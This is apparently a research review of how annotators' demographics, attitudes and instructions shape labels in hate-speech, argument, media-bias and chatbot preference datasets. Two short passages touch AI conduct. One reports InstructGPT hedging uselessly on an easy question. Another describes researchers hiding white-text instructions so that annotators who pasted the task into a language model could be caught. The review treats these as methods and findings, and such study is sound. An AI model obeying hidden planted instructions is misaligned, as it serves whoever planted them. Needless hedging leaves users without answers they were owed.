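Allowing for individual strictness can make a demographic effect disappear. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) found that offensiveness ratings varied with race and age but did not differ between men and women. The racial differences were as large as 0.6 points on a five-point scale. *Who and What?*, whose model allows for individual strictness, includes the same data and finds no clear effect of any trait alone. The 13,036 ratings came from only 262 people, so a few unusually strict people in a small group could have made the whole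 group look stricter. But the model in *Who and What?* also shrinks small or uncertain effects toward zero, so it may have missed some real ones.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) also allows for differences between individual annotators and items, but finds that both demographics and cultural region still help to predict safety ratings. Traits may matter mainly in combination. In one of the datasets in *Who and What?*, neither age nor ideology had a clear effect alone, but older conservatives rated posts as less hateful than younger conservatives did, and older liberals rated them as more hateful than younger liberals did.

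Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, found something similar for requests to chatbots. They asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests from 0 to 100. The instructions gave an example for each end of the scale and told annotators to use their "own values and judgment" in between. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included, while features of the requests, such as a risk to children, explained 27%. Even with this much latitude, knowing a lot about an annotator does little to predict a particular rating.

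Liberal annotators gave lower harm ratings in this study, whereas conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less toxic in *Annotators with Attitudes*. A project therefore can't correct for its annotators' politics by assuming that one side is always more lenient.

A person's other labels may be the strongest predictor of how they will label an item. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a short description of their values. A second model then used the description to predict the person's other ratings. These descriptions were more informative than demographics in every dataset but one of the five, a survey of political opinions.

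This is good evidence that people label consistently, but weaker evidence that their values are the reason. A profile based on someone's ratings may only show that they are strict or that they read the question in a particular way. An independent questionnaire, like the ones Sap's and Jiang's teams used, is a better test of whether attitudes matter.

### Can disagreement be traced to groups?

Even when groups differ on average, members of the same group may disagree widely. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, warns against predicting an individual's labels from their group.

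Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, ask how much polarization could be attributed to any group. By polarization they mean ratings that form separate clusters. Suppose ten people rate a post from 1 to 5, and five choose 1, one chooses 2, nobody chooses 3, one chooses 4 and three choose 5. The main peak is at 1, and the largest rise moving away from it is from one person at 4 to three at 5. Dividing that rise of two by the main peak's height of five gives a polarization score of 0.4. A single peak scores 0, and two equal peaks with nobody between them score 1.

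If men's ratings form one peak and women's another, the ratings are polarized overall but not within either group, so gender accounts for the split. For each post, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos looked for any group of at least three annotators whose ratings weren't polarized, whether or not its members shared a known trait. They found no such group for some posts from *Annotators with Attitudes* and from another large toxicity dataset, but always found one in two datasets of chatbot conversations.

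The number of annotators explains much of this contrast. The toxicity datasets have five or six annotators per post, and the chatbot datasets have about 70 to 120. If eleven people use a five-point scale, at least three must give the same rating, and those three count as an unpolarized group. A search for such a group will therefore always succeed in a large enough sample, even if its members have nothing else in common. The measure is also unreliable with very few annotators. For example, ratings of 1, 1 and 3 count as polarized because nobody chose 2.

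Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos acknowledge that the small samples may have lacked members of the relevant group. They find that estimates improve little beyond 20 annotators per post. The sample of 641 annotators from *Annotators with Attitudes* would exceed that number, but they used that paper's sample with six ratings per post.

They also test known groups by comparing the polarization within each group with that in random groups of the same size. A score of 0 means the group is no different from a random one, and the maximum is 1. In the data from *Annotators with Attitudes*, the scores were 0.09 for men and −0.24 for women, and race had no significant effect. In the chatbot datasets, all significant scores were between −0.13 and 0.13. The highest score in any dataset, 0.53 for transgender annotators, is based on only 31 ratings.

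Their conclusion that gender and race consistently explain polarization overstates these results, since men and women had significant scores in only two of the four datasets. The published formula and explanation also give the score's sign opposite meanings, so it's unclear whether the women in Sap's data agreed with one another unusually often or unusually rarely.

None of these scores is a percentage of disagreement, but the variance estimates come closer to one. They suggest that researchers can trace a modest share of the disagreement to known traits, perhaps a tenth in Sap's data. The rest isn't necessarily noise, since it could include stable opinions that no questionnaire covered.

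### What a single set of instructions can't show

All these associations hold for the instructions the annotators received. In the simple model of latitude, a study with one set of instructions measures only the product of the latitude and the difference between the groups' own opinions. A 10-point gap could mean that the annotators had complete latitude and their opinions differed by 10 points, or equally that they had a quarter of that latitude and their opinions differed by 40. Switching to a fully open question would leave the gap at 10 points in the first case and widen it to 40 in the second.

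*Annotators with Attitudes* shows that attitudes mattered under a very open question, but not how much of the difference a rulebook would have removed. Jiang's results have the opposite limitation, because nobody asked those annotators for their personal opinion of the same posts. Comparing the two studies doesn't show how much a rulebook matters either, because they differ in posts, annotators, countries and attitude scales.

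## Experiments that vary the instructions and record who the annotators are

To separate annotators' opinions from the latitude they had, researchers need to vary the instructions and record who the annotators are. Few have done both, and the fullest example is about arguments, not hate speech. Its results don't follow the pattern the latitude hypothesis predicts.

### Four definitions of an argument

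Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues studied argument mining, in which software searches text for arguments. They took 600 sentences from web documents, half about cloning and half about the minimum wage. They recruited 1,013 Americans through Prolific in four groups: liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. Each annotator received one of four guidelines at random and labeled about ten sentences. Each sentence received 16 labels, one from each group under each guideline.

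The team adapted the guidelines from four published projects, which all wanted to find arguments but defined them differently. The table lists them from least to most demanding, with the p-values for differences in how often groups used each label ("n.s." means not significant):

| Guideline | What annotators look for | Politics | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An opinionated claim | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. |
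| 2 | A claim that clearly supports or contests the topic | ≤ 0.01 | ≤ 0.01 | n.s. |
| 3 | Evidence or reasoning for or against the topic | ≤ 0.0001 | ≤ 0.01 | ≤ 0.01 |
| 4 | Evidence that clearly supports or contests the topic | ≤ 0.001 | ≤ 0.001 | ≤ 0.0001 |

Guideline 1 is the only one that doesn't ask annotators to consider the topic or the stance a sentence takes on it.

One sentence reads "The White House proposed to increase minimum wages to $10.10." Under guideline 1, three of the four annotators called it a claim. Under guideline 3, both conservatives thought it was an argument in support and both liberals thought it wasn't an argument. Under guideline 4, all four rejected it, presumably because a report of a proposal isn't evidence for anything. The strictest definition led the annotators to agree on this sentence, as the latitude hypothesis predicts, but it did not have that effect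 over all 600 sentences.

### How large the gaps were

Under guidelines 2, 3 and 4, men labeled more sentences as arguments than women did, and conservatives labeled more than liberals did. Conservative men labeled the most sentences as arguments. The paper shows these gaps only in charts, where none is much larger than 15 percentage points.

The p-values allow a closer estimate for guidelines 1 and 4, because annotators chose between only two labels under those guidelines. Liberals and conservatives each supplied 1,200 labels per guideline, so the difference between their rates has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The nonsignificant result under guideline 1 implies a political gap of less than 4 points. Under guideline 4, a p-value between 0.0001 and 0.001 implies a gap of about 7 or 8 points. The same calculation gives the same figures for gender.

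So the gaps in this sample grew as the definition became more demanding. But the team didn't test the interaction, and the published figures aren't enough to tell whether the guidelines caused the growth. If the political gap under guideline 1 was just below 4 points, it grew by only about 3 points under guideline 4, with a standard error of 2.9. If it was zero, it grew by about 7 points, and the p-value would be about 0.01. Even that p-value is optimistic, because the calculation treats the ten or so labels from each annotator as independent, as the paper's own tests do. The team released the labels along with the annotators' demographic details, so someone could test the interaction properly.

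The team's pilot study shows how easily a few people's labels can be mistaken for a group difference. It used Mechanical Turk, where the researchers couldn't balance the groups, and a single person supplied all the liberal women's labels under guideline 4. Averaged over the guidelines, liberal women labeled 71% of the sentences as arguments and conservative men 46%, the reverse of the main result. The main study had at least 61 people for every combination of group and guideline, so the group differences it found are much more credible.

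Politics alone doesn't explain the differences between groups, because conservative women labeled more like liberal men than like conservative men. Conservative men were older on average than the other groups, but the team found no sign that age accounted for their higher rate.

### Demanding rules can leave a lot to judge

Guideline 4, the strictest, had the largest group gap and guideline 1, the least strict, had the smallest, so stricter guidelines don't always shrink the gap. One reason may be that a strict definition can still leave annotators a lot to decide. Some strict rules would leave them almost nothing to decide, such as one requiring an argument to contain a number, the word "because" and at least twenty words. A loose rule such as "Mark anything that sounds like an opinion" would leave nearly everything to their judgment.

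Guidelines 2 to 4 add conditions that annotators have to judge for themselves, such as whether a sentence "clearly" supports one side or amounts to evidence. Groups can disagree about each added condition. Suppose group A finds a claim in 80% of sentences and group B in 78%, and the guidelines then change to accept only claims backed by evidence. If A judges that 75% of its claims are backed by evidence and B judges that 65% of its claims are, A now accepts 60% of all sentences and B about 51%. The stricter definition lowers both rates and widens the gap from 2 points to 9.

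Another possible reason is that annotators using guideline 1 don't consider the topic. Deciding whether a sentence supports a higher minimum wage may stir political feelings more than deciding whether it makes a claim. Under the simple model of latitude, the gap between groups can be small because they would judge alike, even if the instructions leave them free to differ. That seems the better explanation for guideline 1, because annotators using it often disagreed with one another.

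Conservatives accepted more sentences overall, and half of the sentences were about cloning. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues had expected politics to matter partly because people who are unsure tend to judge an argument by how it makes them feel. But political feeling should lead conservatives to accept more arguments against a higher minimum wage and fewer for it, which needn't change their total.

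The team also suggests that conservatives may be more reluctant to follow complex guidelines. Someone who skips some conditions will accept more sentences, and guideline 4 has the most conditions. This explanation fits the direction of the gap, but it doesn't account for why conservative women differed so much from conservative men, and the experiment didn't measure how closely anyone followed the guidelines.

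The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the guideline that ignores the topic is also the least demanding. A fifth guideline that required evidence but ignored the topic would help separate them.

### Did the groups read the guidelines differently?

Agreement was low under every guideline, with Cohen's kappa between men and women, or between liberals and conservatives, reaching only about 0.2. The original projects had reported kappas of 0.45 to 0.72 for guidelines 2 to 4, though only about 0.4 for non-experts using guideline 3. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues take the low figures as a sign that social groups interpret the guidelines differently.

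The design makes it hard to tell whether low agreement between groups reflects group differences or only differences between individuals. Each group supplied one label per sentence under each guideline, so nobody can check whether two liberal women would have agreed more than a liberal woman and a conservative man. Kappa was highest between groups that shared a gender or a political leaning, which is some evidence that groups matter.

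### What models learned from each group

The team trained BERT on each group's labels for one topic and tested it on the other topic. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of arguments that the model finds with the share of its finds that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. Each range in the table covers tests against the labels of all four groups.

| Guideline | Trained on liberal women | Trained on liberal men | Trained on conservative women | Trained on conservative men |
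|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.70–0.72 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.66–0.68 |
| 2 | 0.51–0.54 | 0.63–0.68 | 0.36–0.39 | 0.72–0.79 |
| 3 | 0.65–0.68 | 0.70–0.74 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.71–0.82 |
| 4 | 0.43–0.48 | 0.45–0.51 | 0.41–0.46 | 0.51–0.55 |

Whose labels the model learned from could double the score under guideline 2 but made little difference under guideline 1. Which group supplied the test labels mattered much less.

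The high scores for models trained on conservative men's labels don't mean that those labels are better, because F1 favors models that label many sentences as arguments. If 65% of the test sentences are arguments, a model that labels every sentence as an argument scores 0.79, and if 45% are, it still scores 0.62. Conservative men labeled the most sentences as arguments, so a model trained on their labels would tend to do the same. The training sets were also tiny, with one label for each of 300 sentences, so the very low scores for models trained on conservative women's labels under guideline 2 could be due to chance.

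A second test better shows how much guidelines and annotators each matter. The team trained BERT on about 17,000 sentences from the project behind guideline 3 and scored it against the new labels. F1 averaged about 0.71 against labels made under guideline 3 and 0.59 against those made under guideline 4, a difference of 0.12. Under any one guideline, scores for the four annotator groups differed by at most 0.04. By this measure, the choice of guideline mattered about three times as much as the annotators' group.

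The groups differed most in this test under guideline 1, even though they hadn't differed significantly there in how often they used each label. This is presumably because they had chosen different sentences.

### Three concepts for each kind of media bias

Wessel and colleagues also varied the definition and recorded annotators' attitudes. Their 354 annotators each rated six of 300 news articles for bias in language, gender, politics and context, using one of three definitions for each kind of bias. One definition of bias in language covers loaded words, such as saying that police "crushed a mob" rather than dispersed a crowd. Another covers grammar that hides who did something, and the third covers demeaning labels for people.

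The concept affected the average rating for all four kinds of bias, while the length of the definition hardly mattered. The effect of the concept was small compared with the disagreement among individuals. It was largest for bias in language, where the concept explained only 4.4% of the variance in ratings. Among annotators given the same definition, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39 overall, and two people rating the same article differed by an average of 1.36 points on the six-point scale.

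The limit of 0.10 points on the effects of annotators' politics and gender attitudes comes from an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect larger than a chosen size. Wessel and colleagues don't say whether the limit applies to each step on the political scale or to the difference between its two ends.

The 0.10-point limit on the effect of politics almost certainly doesn't refer to the difference between the most liberal and most conservative annotators. Ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so with this sample the estimate of that difference would have a standard error of around 0.10, which is too large to show that the difference is smaller than 0.10. If the limit is per step on the political scale, the two groups could differ by as much as 0.7 points, and if it is per standard deviation, by about 0.3. Either difference would be larger than the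 0.19 points separating the most different concepts of political bias. The true effect of politics could still be zero, but the test doesn't establish that politics matters less than the definition for every kind of bias.

Political effects could also be canceling out. The articles came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and the paper doesn't report whether liberals saw more bias in conservative outlets and conservatives saw more in liberal ones.

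The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the latitude hypothesis, especially since Wessel and colleagues didn't design the definitions to differ in latitude. They checked whether the concept changed the effect of gender attitudes, but didn't report doing the same for politics. Their result does resemble the one for guideline 1 in the argument experiment, because in both, people disagreed a lot but didn't divide clearly by politics.

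### Language models followed the definitions more closely

Wessel and colleagues gave the same articles and definitions to four language models. The table shows the largest difference in average rating between any two concepts:

| Who rated the articles | Language | Gender | Political | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1.47 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
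| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

Changing the definition shifted the models' ratings 1.3 to 4 times as much as it shifted people's, except for Llama's ratings of gender bias, which were almost at the minimum under every concept.

Wessel and colleagues suggest that people's general idea of bias influences their ratings whichever definition they read, while models take the wording more literally. This is plausible, and it would mean that definitions constrain people less than they constrain models. Another possibility is that some people barely read the definition.

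However, replacing people with models wouldn't remove the annotator's influence. The models' average ratings were 2.09 to 2.45, compared with 3.11 for people, a difference about as large as the definition's biggest effect on people. Ratings from GPT-4o and Claude also correlated much more strongly with each other (0.73 to 0.82) than models' ratings did with people's (0.26 to 0.51). A developer who checked one model's labels against another's could easily miss a bias they shared.

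### Asking annotators to look for evidence

Instructions can reduce political disagreement between annotators without changing the definition they apply. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned American annotators to one of three procedures for rating how misleading a news article was, from 1 to 7. One group only read the article. Another also searched for evidence and pasted in the best link they found. A third reviewed links the second group had found, including the most popular ones among liberals, moderates and conservatives. For each article and procedure, the team collected ratings from 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives.

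Both ways of using evidence reduced partisan disagreement. The researchers assigned the procedures at random and measured the disagreement under each, so this result comes about as close as any in these experiments to showing that instructions can change partisan disagreement.

Dropout could explain part of the result for annotators who searched. Of those assigned to search, 28% passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those who just read, so the searchers who remained may have been unusually careful. But 39% of the annotators assigned to review other people's links passed, so dropout is a much less likely explanation for their improvement.

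Resnick and colleagues measured disagreement by correlating liberals' average rating of each article with conservatives'. If conservatives rated every article exactly one point higher, the correlation would still be perfect. The correlation can also rise because each group's averages become less noisy, even if political views influence the ratings as much as before. The result therefore shows that liberals and conservatives came closer to ranking the articles in the same order, but one side may still have rated them more harshly.

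Evidence reduced annotators' need to guess about the facts but, unlike a rulebook, left the definition of "misleading" as open as before.

### When the facts are settled but the verdict isn't

Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, found that people who are given the same facts can still disagree about what to do. They showed news headlines to 1,120 Democrats and Republicans and told them that fact-checkers had established that each one was false. When asked whether the social media company should remove each headline, Democrats wanted to remove 69% of them and Republicans 34%.

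Participants didn't always accept the fact-checkers' verdict, and rated about 20% of the headlines as accurate. Democrats believed 25% of the headlines that favored their own party and 11% of those that favored Republicans. Republicans believed 32% of the headlines that favored their own party and 21% of those that favored Democrats. So political loyalty still had some influence on what participants believed, even after they were told the headlines were false. But when Appel and colleagues counted only the participants who agreed that a headline was false, Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed.

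Participants had no policy to apply, so the decision was entirely theirs. The gap was large, as the latitude hypothesis predicts for such a question. But every participant answered the same open question, so the survey can't show whether a written removal policy would have narrowed the gap.

The result suggests how a detailed definition can fail to get political groups to agree in an annotation project. A platform could define "false" so carefully that everyone agrees which posts are false, then ask whether each post is "harmful enough to remove". Most of the disagreement might move to the second question.

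### Asking what other people would say

Researchers can also set annotators' own opinions aside by asking them what other people would answer. This question has a correct answer in principle, because researchers can ask those people. For *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023), Democrats, Republicans and Independents rated how offensive they found YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, and predicted how offensive members of the other two groups would find each comment. About 20 people rated each comment, including at least six from each group.

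If a question about other people left less room for politics, two groups should agree more about a third group's reaction than about their own. Weerasooriya and colleagues report Cohen's kappa between the groups' majority answers, which allows a comparison for the 1,110 comments on general politics:

| Groups compared | Own reactions | Predictions for the third group |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Independents | 0.43 | 0.49 |
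| Republicans and Independents | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Agreement rose in all three rows, but only by 0.03 to 0.06. On comments about guns and abortion, most kappas were close to zero for both kinds of question.

The predictions weren't very accurate either. Democrats' predictions of Republicans' reactions matched the actual reactions with a kappa of 0.37, only slightly better than Democrats' own reactions did (0.34). Independents' predictions of Republicans' reactions were slightly less accurate (0.35) than their own reactions would have been (0.39).

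Predictions failed most clearly on abortion. Republicans and Independents agreed fairly well about what Democrats would find offensive, with a kappa of 0.57, the highest in the study, but their predictions matched Democrats' actual reactions no better than chance (−0.05 for Republicans and 0.00 for Independents). They seem to have shared a stereotype of Democrats. Someone who looked only at agreement would have thought this question worked best.

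The same people answered both kinds of question, so their own reactions may have influenced their predictions. Randomly assigning each annotator to one kind of question would show whether asking only about others works better.

Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, reanalyzed the data using each annotator's individual answers instead of the majority answers. Members of the same political group agreed with each other about as much when predicting someone else's reactions (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.14 to 0.22) as when giving their own (0.14 to 0.21).

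Pandita and colleagues compare the method to Bayesian truth serum, which asks people for their own opinion and for an estimate of how others will answer. The technique relies on the idea that people tend to overestimate how common their own view is. That tendency makes predictions useful for detecting what someone believes, but it's a drawback for researchers who hoped to leave those beliefs out.

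Predictions can even exaggerate political differences. In *Illusory interparty disagreement*, Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) asked 3,357 Americans which hateful posts they would remove if they ran a social media platform, then asked them to predict what a typical Republican and a typical Democrat would do. In their own decisions, supporters of both parties were more likely to remove posts attacking Black or Jewish people than posts attacking white people. Democrats removed more posts overall, typically by 10 to 20 percentage points.

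Democrats and Republicans predicted a sharper conflict over whom to protect than there was. Democrats overestimated how often Republicans would remove posts attacking white people and underestimated how often they would remove posts attacking Black people. Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove posts attacking white or Jewish people. A platform that asked its annotators what the other party would want removed could end up with a dataset that exaggerates the political divide.

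An instruction can tell annotators to set aside their own opinions and still leave them plenty of latitude, because they have to imagine other people's reactions and their politics affect what they imagine. Researchers who want to know what Republicans find offensive should therefore ask Republicans.

### Does the latitude hypothesis hold?

Experiments haven't shown that annotators' attitudes matter mainly when the instructions let annotators apply them. None of these studies both measured annotators' attitudes and tested whether those attitudes had less effect under detailed rules than under an open question about the same posts.

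A simple version of the hypothesis, that more demanding guidelines produce smaller gaps between groups, looks wrong. In the argument experiment, the gaps were larger under the most demanding guideline than under the least demanding one. This is only one experiment, without a formal test of the interaction, but it is the best test available, so this version of the hypothesis shouldn't guide dataset design.

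A narrower version is almost true by definition, because if the rules fully determine every label and everyone follows them, attitudes cannot affect the labels. It is unclear how close real guidelines come to this. Annotators using Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines agreed enough to limit the gap between two equal camps to about 12 points. That is strong control for a task as contentious as hate speech, but the gaps of 7 or 8 points under guideline 4 would fit within it. Annotators who agree very well could therefore still divide by politics to that extent.

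Giving annotators room to disagree also isn't enough to produce a political gap. They had plenty of room under guideline 1 and in the media-bias experiment, and they did disagree, but mostly not along political lines. The evidence better fits the idea that attitudes affect labels when both the question touches on those attitudes and the rules leave the answer open. If so, a new rule should reduce a political gap if it replaces a contested judgment with something annotators can check. It may widen the gap if it adds another contested judgment, such as whether a sentence "clearly" supports one side.

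A direct test would be affordable. Suppose flag rates vary among annotators in each political group with a standard deviation of 15 points, and detailed rules cut the gap between liberals and conservatives from 10 points to 5. An experiment with two groups and two sets of instructions would then need about 1,100 annotators to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. That is only slightly more than Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues recruited.

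## Preference datasets: what annotators were told and what was left to them

Nearly all the experiments so far used posts, sentences or news articles. There is less evidence about the comparisons used to train chatbots, because a developer usually collects them once, with one set of instructions. But several developers have described their instructions, which left very different amounts to the annotators' judgment.

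### Three practices from 2022

OpenAI kept the most control. It hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, an early model that follows users' requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that the researchers wrote detailed instructions for each task, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and chose annotators partly for agreeing with them. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked AI answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each test.

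The instructions for the final evaluation defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", gave examples of each, and included a rule for conflicts. Under that rule, annotators were usually to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They were to favor the more helpful answer only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. Annotators still had to decide what counted as "much" and "slightly", and the published excerpt ends with an instruction to use their best judgment.

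Annotators were told to put helpfulness first when they labeled the preference model's training data, but they followed the opposite priority when they judged the finished model. The researchers didn't use this switch to measure an instruction effect. They wrote that the exact effect of different instructions on the labels and the model's behavior needed more study.

OpenAI's researchers suspect that one instruction affected InstructGPT. They had told annotators to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and the model hedged even on easy questions. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say.

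Early in the project, the researchers asked annotators to judge whether an answer was "potentially harmful". This took too much guesswork about how people would use the answer, so the researchers replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer denigrates a protected class.

Anthropic left far more to its annotators. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), it mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". Annotators chatted with a model, saw two answers at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more *harmful* answer. They got some guidance, including that "lying isn't helpful", but the team didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. Annotators often preferred answers with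 web links that didn't work.

The team selected annotators for the quality of their conversations, not for whether they agreed with anyone. Roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data when the team made its selection, so the "wisdom of the crowd" that the researchers hoped would make up for light checking came from a fairly small group. When the researchers later compared annotators' choices with their own, the two matched only about 63% of the time.

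Even when annotators had this much latitude, the question they answered made a great difference. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained mainly on the helpfulness choices did much worse than chance at predicting the harmlessness choices, and vice versa. This makes sense, because refusing to help plan a bank robbery is harmless but not helpful. The conversations also differed, so this isn't a clean test of the instructions. But a developer can evidently steer the preference model by choosing which word to ask about, even without defining it.

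DeepMind asked annotators both narrow questions and an open one about Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. For *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". An annotator received one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and then said whether it had. In a separate task, annotators picked the best of several answers. The team trained one model to predict rule violations and others to predict preferences, then used them all to train Sparrow. Annotators therefore had little latitude on matters the rules covered, but a lot in deciding what else makes an answer good.

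### Why comparing these datasets isn't an experiment

OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, while Anthropic's agreed with the company's researchers about 63% of the time. These percentages measure different kinds of agreement, and the gap between them may not be due to OpenAI's instructions, because almost everything else differed too. OpenAI's annotators ranked between four and nine answers to requests that mostly came from customers, whereas Anthropic's chose between two answers in conversations they had started themselves. The answers came from different models. Of the 19 OpenAI annotators who completed a survey, more came from the Philippines and Bangladesh than from the United States, while Anthropic recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk and others through the freelancing site Upwork.

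OpenAI changed its instructions as its researchers worked out what they wanted to measure, and Bai and colleagues warn that their annotator pool changed during the project.

Because OpenAI screened its annotators, those who rank answers as the researchers would may be following the instructions, or they may have already agreed with the researchers when they were hired. Coyne sees InstructGPT's annotators as extensions of the designers, and Anthropic's and DeepMind's as sources of evidence, but the instructions and the hiring could both have contributed to this difference.

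OpenAI's checks suggest that screening had a limited effect. The researchers hired a second group of annotators from the same companies without a screening test. These annotators liked InstructGPT's answers about as much as the screened ones did, and agreed with each other 77% of the time, slightly more than the screened group. In another check, the researchers divided the screened annotators into five groups and trained preference models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out.

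A loss of about 3 points suggests that the models mostly learned something the annotators had in common. That could be the instructions or tastes that most people share, such as a liking for clear, relevant answers.

### Written rules for people and for models

Some projects since then have published more of their instructions. *Cheems* (2025), which describes how to build preference models for Chinese, includes its guidelines for annotators. Annotators scored each answer against written criteria, which differed by type of request, and directly compared answers with equal scores. *PLLuM* (2025), about a family of Polish language models, reports that annotators received training materials based on national AI ethics guidelines and standards for non-discriminatory language. Some of the values in that dataset may therefore come from whoever wrote the national guidelines, rather than from the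 developers or the annotators.

Published instructions can also be very open-ended. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) prints the full document given to its annotators, who were asked to choose the AI-generated research plan they preferred. After catching one annotator using a language model in a pilot, the researchers added warnings and hidden instructions in white text that would reach a model if an annotator copied the task into it. Without such checks, a dataset of "human" preferences may partly record a model's preferences.

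Other developers openly use models to do the labeling. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers using a list of written principles. Buyl and colleagues note Anthropic's explanation that the model considered one principle at a time. Each principle is used over many comparisons, but if two principles favor different answers, the outcome depends on which one happened to be used, and nobody has decided which should take priority.

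The model also has to interpret the principles, and Coyne points out that its understanding of a word like "harmful" comes from the text it learned from. For example, the *Cheems* project prompts a model to annotate answers "from a Chinese perspective" and leaves it to determine what that perspective is.

Switching from human annotators to models often means changing the instructions too. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) argues that people work best with concise guidelines and can ask about unclear cases, while models can't ask during labeling and so need the rules spelled out. A developer who makes both changes at once can't tell which one altered the labels.

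*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, largely avoids this problem. Its 18 bilingual annotators followed guidelines that mirrored GPT-4o's instructions and used the same four categories: safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous. On a sample of 3,000 AI answers, their labels agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.64. The study doesn't show how much of this agreement came from the guidelines, because nobody labeled the answers without them.

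*Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), a safety evaluation, gave its model judge less latitude than its human judges. Three trained experts judged answers against a general specification of prohibited content, while the model judge received a checklist written for the particular request. An answer counted as unsafe if it triggered at least one item and no exemption applied. Most of the judgment in such a system goes into writing the checklist. The evaluation tested finished models rather than producing training data, but the same kind of checklist could be used to produce preference labels.

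### How far principles settle a choice

Buyl and colleagues tried to measure how much of a preference dataset a list of principles could have decided. They took pairs of answers that human annotators had already compared, and for each principle asked which answer followed it better. The result was +1 for one answer, −1 for the other, or 0 if the principle favored neither. Each pair then falls into one of three categories:

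- *Consensus:* at least one principle favors an answer, and none favors the other answer.
- *Conflict:* at least one principle favors each answer.
- *Indifference:* no principle favors either answer.

In one pair from Anthropic's data, a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. Answer A offers to discuss how belief in God can be good for the friend, while answer B asks how the user wants to persuade them. Of the 21 principles, "balance both sides" and "avoid harm" favored A, "be helpful" and "be obedient" favored B, and the other 17 favored neither. The principles therefore conflict on this pair, and an annotator could choose either answer without going against them as a whole.

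The annotator chose A. Buyl and colleagues count this as a win for each principle that favored A over each principle that favored B, which makes four wins. They then rank the principles using all such wins in the dataset, much as chess federations rate players from their game results.

If "be helpful" and "be obedient" had favored neither answer, the pair would have been a consensus for A. An annotator who chose B would then have gone against every principle that applied. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrariness:

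$$\text{arbitrariness} = \frac{\text{consensus pairs where the annotator chose the other answer}}{\text{all consensus pairs where the annotator made a choice}}$$

They applied these measures to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from the PKU-Alignment group. The principles conflicted in only 15 to 20% of pairs, and the rest were cases of consensus or indifference. Human arbitrariness was 28.9% on Anthropic's data and 14.4% on PKU's.

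These percentages are shares of the consensus pairs, not of the whole dataset. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would go against the principles on 50% of those pairs. The 28.9% for Anthropic's data is what we would expect if annotators followed the principles on about 42% of the consensus pairs and tossed a coin on the rest. For PKU's data, the corresponding figure is about 71%.

### Principles the annotators never saw

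Nobody had asked the annotators to follow these principles, which is a problem for that reading. Buyl and colleagues took the 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a separate project that gathered them from the public, because neither dataset came with a complete list. They then had GPT-4o decide which answer each principle favored. Their arbitrariness score therefore measures how often annotators disagreed with GPT-4o's application of another project's principles.

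Anthropic's annotators may have scored badly for following their instructions. In this part of the dataset, their task was to pick the more harmful answer, and training treats the other one as preferred. Suppose one answer is more helpful but also somewhat more harmful, and GPT-4o marks only "be helpful" as applicable. The pair then counts as a consensus for the helpful answer, and an annotator who correctly identifies that answer as the more harmful one raises the arbitrariness score. "Be helpful" and "be obedient" ranked near the bottom of the principles, as one would expect if the annotators were looking for harm.

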